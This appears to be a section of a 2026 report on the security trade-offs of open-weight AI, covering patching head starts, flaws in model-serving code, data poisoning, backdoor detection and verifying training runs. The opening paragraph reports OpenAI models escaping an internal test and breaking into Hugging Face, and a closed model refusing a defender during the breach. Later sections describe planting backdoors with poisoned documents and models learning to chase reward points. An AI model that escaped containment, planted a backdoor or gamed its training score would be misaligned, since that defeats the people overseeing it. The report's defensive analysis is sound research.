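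The best-known defensive use of published weights came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open model, after a closed model refused to help. Axios identifies the open model as GLM-5.2 and says Hugging Face used it to investigate the breach.

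This is good evidence that safeguards can block a defender in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for publishing the weights of every strong model, because a closed developer could also solve the problem by approving security teams in advance. Even with approval, though, a defender who relies on a hosted model can lose access for unrelated reasons. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that Anthropic had to take Mythos 5 offline for about two weeks in June during a dispute with the US government over a way to bypass the model's safeguards. On 26 June the government let roughly 100 vetted US organisations use it again. By then, anyone in the world could download GLM-5.2, which had come out ten days earlier.

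Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. Papadatos is right about hospitals that run their own old software. Delangue's argument works better for a large hosting company, which can install one new defence for thousands of customers.

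On 27 July dozens of companies led by Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, to develop open tools for cyber defence. Many of them had just signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Nvidia, which sells the chips that people use to run such models, argued that defenders who can't inspect, adapt and run advanced AI themselves are least able to respond when speed matters most.

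The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* says that open source succeeded by being "observable" and that AI needs the same principle. The comparison is reasonable for the software around a model, such as the code that controls what an agent may do. It works less well for weights, since auditors can't read them and often miss behaviours researchers have planted. The Alliance, now a Linux Foundation project, also proposes a confidential exchange for AI incidents and near misses, which could help defenders whether or not the models are open.

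Anthropic didn't join. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted the government to test every model above a certain capability before release, whether open or closed, but would not support a ban on open weights. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the weights came out, too late to affect the decision to release them.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

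On 6 October Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the warnings about them had been wrong. He wrote that GLM-5.3 was by all measures about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, and that little had visibly changed in the month since GLM-5.3's weights came out. He argued that if Mythos's weights had come out by accident in April, there would have been more security incidents, but the world would have been "more or less fine".

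He returned to the claim on 30 October, after the "Black October" incidents, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stood by it but admitted that he was nervous and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability without predicting collapse.

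Lambert had some good reasons for his original view. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", but nothing that clearly fits that description followed GLM-5.3's release. An exploit is also only one part of an attack. For example, Epoch AI's Firefox exploits would work only on people who visited the attacker's web page.

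But a quiet month is weak evidence. Criminals need time to build a new model into their operations, and victims may not discover a break-in for months. Attacks that used GLM-5.3 are also hard to identify. Anthropic can check its records when somebody misuses Claude, but Z.ai has no record of what people do with downloaded weights. So we would expect few attacks to be publicly linked to GLM-5.3 even if many criminals were using it. Axios reports that researchers had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government before GLM-5.3's weights came out, so some attackers were already using open tools.

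A release in April would have given attackers the model before defenders had used it on anything. By late August, Mozilla had fixed the 271 Firefox bugs that Mythos Preview found, and the partners in Project Glasswing had been searching their own software for months. The calm after August is therefore weak evidence of what an April release would have meant for Firefox.

This evidence is more informative about neglected software. Maintainers had repaired only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, so much open-source code was probably almost as vulnerable in August as in April. Attackers with GLM-5.3 have not visibly caused a disaster there either. This supports Lambert's view, at least for the first few months, and suggests that something other than a lack of flaws limits how much damage criminals do. Two possible limits are the number of skilled criminals and the difficulty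 of making money from a break-in. A better agent could make up for a shortage of skilled criminals.

"Fine" was also too vague to test. Lambert distinguishes between technology companies having to work harder and public infrastructure going down. A forecast with a specific number of hospital closures or days of lost service would have let people check who was right.

### What does a head start buy?

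AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time" for defenders. The value of that time depends on how many fixes users install before it ends.

Suppose a new closed model can find 100 flaws in a set of programs. Defenders with early access find 60 of them, and somebody publishes an equally good open model five months later. If users have installed fixes for 12% of the 60 by then, attackers can still exploit about 93 flaws. If users have installed fixes for 90%, attackers can exploit 46. If users install fixes at the slower rate, doubling the head start to ten months would remove only about seven more flaws.

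The 12% figure is only a rough guide because it is the share of Anthropic's reports for which maintainers had released a fix by early November. Maintainers tend to repair the worst flaws first, so the danger should fall faster than the number of unfixed flaws. Even so, faster repair would make every future head start more valuable to defenders, while a longer delay helps only once.

Z.ai's two-week delay was short by this standard, about a tenth of the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Two weeks is long enough for a browser with weekly updates to ship fixes that are already written, but not for a project like PHP, which took 58 days to repair its two flaws. In ordinary disclosure, the vendor uses the delay to repair the flaw that the researcher will describe. Z.ai could strengthen GLM-5.3 during its two weeks, but only other people could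 repair the software that attackers would use it on.

The benefits also go mainly to those with early access. Companies that weren't Glasswing partners gained only if they used the partners' software or a project whose flaws Anthropic reported. GLM-5.3 may have been the first model of its kind that a small company outside that group could use freely. A longer period of restricted access would have protected such a company from some attackers, but would also have kept it from checking its own code.

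According to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, security agencies in five English-speaking countries believed they could no longer keep AI hacking skills from malicious people. Uren agreed in June, soon after GLM-5.2 came out. That was slightly early, since Mythos Preview was still far better at building exploits. But nobody can take back GLM-5.3's published weights, so restricting a new model now helps only to the extent that it is better than GLM-5.3 or the next open model.

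The head start can even make things worse for people who install updates late, because attackers can use the next open model to turn fixes published during the head start into exploits. Suppose a partner finds a flaw in the clinic's software on the first day of a five-month head start. The vendor takes three months to ship a fix, and the clinic takes another three to install it. In the last month before the clinic installs the fix, anyone can download a model capable of exploiting the flaw and use the published fix to locate it.

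## What does publishing training code and data add?

Publishing a model's training code and data lets outsiders look for ordinary flaws in the code, search the data for poisoned examples and, for a few small models, confirm that the weights came from the stated training. They can't do these checks with the weights alone. But other developers can also learn from this material how to build capable models with less computing power, and nobody can take that knowledge back. It is unknown how much of this knowledge spreads through published code.

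### The software around the model

The code that trains a model or runs it for users is ordinary software. AI agents can read and test it, and maintainers can usually fix a flaw without changing the weights.

In November 2025 the security company Oligo described a flaw that had spread between AI frameworks because programmers copied each other's code. Large models often run as several programs that exchange messages over a network. The faulty code unpacked these messages with pickle, a Python format that can carry commands as well as data, and didn't check who had sent them. Anyone who could reach the right network port could run commands on the server. Oligo first found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack, then almost identical lines in vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, which many companies use to run models.

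Model files can carry pickle commands too. PyTorch, the most popular library for training models, has a loading mode that is supposed to load weights but block commands. In April 2025 its developers disclosed that, in older versions, a specially made file could run commands even in that mode. If the clinic had used that mode, as PyTorch advised, it could still have lost control of a computer by opening a downloaded model.

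Once someone has described a flaw like these, an AI agent can search every public framework for the same pattern. Attackers can do the same, but the fix is often only a few lines. Keeping training code private gives limited protection, since most developers build on the same public frameworks.

Auditing doesn't help when a problem is already public. Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many computers, by default accepted jobs from anyone who could reach its control panel. Its developers expected owners to keep it on a private network, but many didn't. Researchers described the danger in 2023, and two years later Oligo found attackers hijacking exposed Ray systems to mine cryptocurrency.

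Mistakes in training code can also damage the model. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in environments, which are programs that set a task and score the result. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic released in December, says the company runs thousands of environments, and that intense training on one badly designed score can give a model a habit of chasing points. An AI agent could read each environment before training and look for ways to score without doing the task. If a developer publishes its environments, outsiders can look for these flaws too.

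### Searching the training data

In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of several sizes. For the largest model, they made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Someone with the training data can search it directly for the poisoned documents.

Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute released in late 2025, trained on about six trillion tokens. Having an AI model read all of them once would cost $600,000 at ten cents per million tokens. Reading a random 1% would cost $6,000 and have a 92% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned documents. But the sample would contain only two or three of them on average, among tens of millions of other documents, and the model would have to recognise one. This is easy if the document contains a strange phrase followed by gibberish, but much harder if the trigger is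 a topic and every poisoned document looks normal.

Publishing training data has helped outsiders find illegal material in it. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators. LAION took the dataset down and released a cleaned version the next year, but this did not change models already trained on the old version.

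Publishing data can also help an attacker poison it. LAION's datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that some of the addresses had expired, so anyone could buy them and change what later users would download. They calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of the images in one such dataset. A publisher can largely prevent this by including a hash of each image so users can detect changes.

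Some data should stay private no matter what an auditor might learn from it. If the clinic trains its email sorter on patients' letters, publishing the letters would do more harm than most flaws the search could reveal.

### Tracing a behaviour to its source

If the clinic's email model is biased against older patients, an auditor with the training data can check whether staff put those patients' messages last in the examples. The Allen Institute's OlmoTrace tool finds passages in the Olmo models' training text that match a model's answer word for word. A match is only a clue, because the model might have given the same answer without that passage.

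To test the clue, the auditor can remove the suspect examples, repeat the training and see whether the bias disappears. Repeating all of the training would be far too expensive for most auditors, but fully open developers often publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor can start from a checkpoint saved just before training reached those examples.

Checkpoints can also show when the bias appeared. If there are 1,000 checkpoints and the bias persists once it starts, she can test the middle one, discard the half that doesn't contain the change, and repeat. She will find the interval in which the bias appeared after about ten tests. She then needs to search only the training data used in that interval, if the developer recorded the order of the data.

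### Checking that the weights came from the stated training

So far the auditor has trusted the developer's word about the data. A dishonest developer could publish a clean dataset and secretly train on 250 more documents. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a hash of the weights identifies the file but not the process that produced it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out two tests for verifying declared training. The declared training must produce the weights, and it must be infeasible to invent a false record that would also produce them.

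Training the model again and comparing the weights is expensive and doesn't work as the first test, because the weights won't match even if nobody cheated. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips split long sums into thousands of parts and combine them in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that these tiny differences can build up over a run until the weights differ noticeably.

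The auditor also needs records that many developers don't publish or never kept, including the starting weights, the random numbers, the exact software versions and the order of the data. With ordinary tools, changing the number of chips can change that order. A run that starts from different random weights produces a different but equally valid model, so *SciCheck* (2026) recomputes only short stretches of training from a recorded starting point.

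In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights using software that removes differences between machines' results. The software adds numbers in the same order on every chip, rounds them the same way and fixes the order of the data. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 training steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and should get the same result, down to the last bit.

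Nobody can replay the whole run on one such computer, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. The volunteers would have to check nearly every step to rule out a small backdoor. If a developer hid data in ten of 100,000 steps, an auditor who replayed 1,000 random steps would have only about a 10% chance of replaying any of those ten. A perfect replay also doesn't show that the published data is harmless, so somebody still has to search it.

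Other methods let developers keep their training private. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a short fingerprint of the weights and hashes of the data at each step, and replay a few random steps as a check. An outsider can then ask whether a particular document was in the training data. On a model with two billion weights, the method added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

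The fast version of their system relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers, and it assumes that the developer can't forge the program or take it apart. That assumption looks like the weakest part of the system. Machine auditing is making such disguises less useful, since Spence and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra understood deliberately protected binaries almost as well as ordinary ones.

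Purely cryptographic proofs avoid that assumption, but Liu and Sharma cite one that takes nearly a second per training step for a model with ten million weights, and Olmo 3's largest version has over 3,000 times as many. *OVIG* (2026) is more practical. It replays training on different hardware and tolerates the small differences this causes, though a careful cheater might stay within the tolerance.

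An auditor can also check a model whose developer publishes nothing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes sending the complete training record to a data centre that both sides trust and rerunning parts of the training there. But OPEN-1B and the model in the largest Witnesses test are far smaller than the models that governments worry about, and these methods may be harder to use on training runs spread across many thousands of chips.

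### CISA's advice on "open source" AI

A CISA guide tells US federal agencies to judge "open source" AI differently from other open-source software. Open Source For You's *CISA Releases Federal Guidance, C4 Framework For Open Source Software* (2026) dates the guide to 30 July. According to CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*, the guide describes open-source software as no more or less risky than other software, with the main advantage that agencies can check the code themselves. A model can have an open-source licence without giving agencies anything comparable to check.

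Before using such a model, an agency should find out whether it can see enough of the training data and process. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* reports that an agency that can't should treat the model as proprietary software whose origins are only partly known, and manage the risk more strictly. *Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier CISA post by two of its open-source specialists, Cable and Black, stressed what AI developers could learn from open-source software. Black has since left CISA and praised the new guide, especially its warning about using unverifiable models on sensitive networks.

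The advice is sensible, because published weights are closer to a binary than to source code. But an agency can see the stated data more easily than it can confirm that the developer used only that data. Olmo 3's openness, for example, might satisfy an agency without proving that the model's weights came from the published training. The rule also shouldn't push agencies towards closed hosted models, which usually reveal even less.

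In *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Markovic (2026) describes later guidance that organisations should verify a model's origin before testing it and add their own safety controls. Checking the origin would catch a file that somebody had swapped on a download site, but not a backdoor that the original developer had planted. To guard against such a backdoor, the clinic would do better to limit what the model can do, for example by letting it sort messages but not send any.

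### Do training methods spread capability?

Published methods can help people build many later models, not just use the one whose weights were published. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines progress in AI software as reaching the same capability with less training compute, through better algorithms or better data.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding that figure, which laws in California and New York use to decide which models face the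 strictest rules.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that training efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. A group that could not afford the original run might be able to afford the later one, but only if it knew the new methods. Publishing an efficient method may therefore matter as much as publishing one set of weights.

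Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A published recipe might help a newcomer most by reducing the compute needed for experiments, since the newcomer can copy what worked and skip the failed attempts.

The training data may be more useful to others than the code. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public datasets and public model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that many design improvements were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible.

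Since the two gains were mostly independent, they combine to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year, which is much slower than sixfold. The two estimates are hard to compare because they cover different periods and kinds of model, but methods that companies never published may explain part of the gap. Patel and Han also studied only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at this, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. Much of the valuable know-how is probably in the later reinforcement learning.

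Kaplan's figures quickly led to an argument about whether publishing methods is safe. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) discussed Plan A, a proposal for developers to publish algorithmic advances while governments monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training needs less compute than the planners assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters could use those advances too. Forum user Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan had said "most" models, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guessed that matching Claude Fable 5 would take about that many, even with the newest methods.

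None of this shows that methods spread because code is published. A paper may explain the idea well enough for others to use it, or an employee may take it to a new job. The students who rebuilt GPT-2 worked from OpenAI's paper but also adapted the published code of a similar model called Grover, so their case doesn't show whether the paper alone would have been enough.

Researchers could measure how much code adds to a paper by giving one group of AI agents the paper and another group the paper and its code, with the same computing budget, then comparing how much compute each group needs to reach the same score. The ratio would be a source-access factor for training methods. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems given the original code and data reproduced published results about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. That shows agents can use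 published code, but not whether they need it.

Records of real projects could also show whether publishing code helps other developers adopt a method. The code probably mattered if they adopted the method soon after its code came out, but not in the months when only the paper was public. It probably mattered less if they adopted the method soon after hiring someone who had worked on it. Copied mistakes would be the clearest sign that developers used the published code. Oligo traced one flaw through several frameworks, which shows that developers copy each other's serving code. Unusual settings or errors that reappear in other developers' training code could show that they copied that too.
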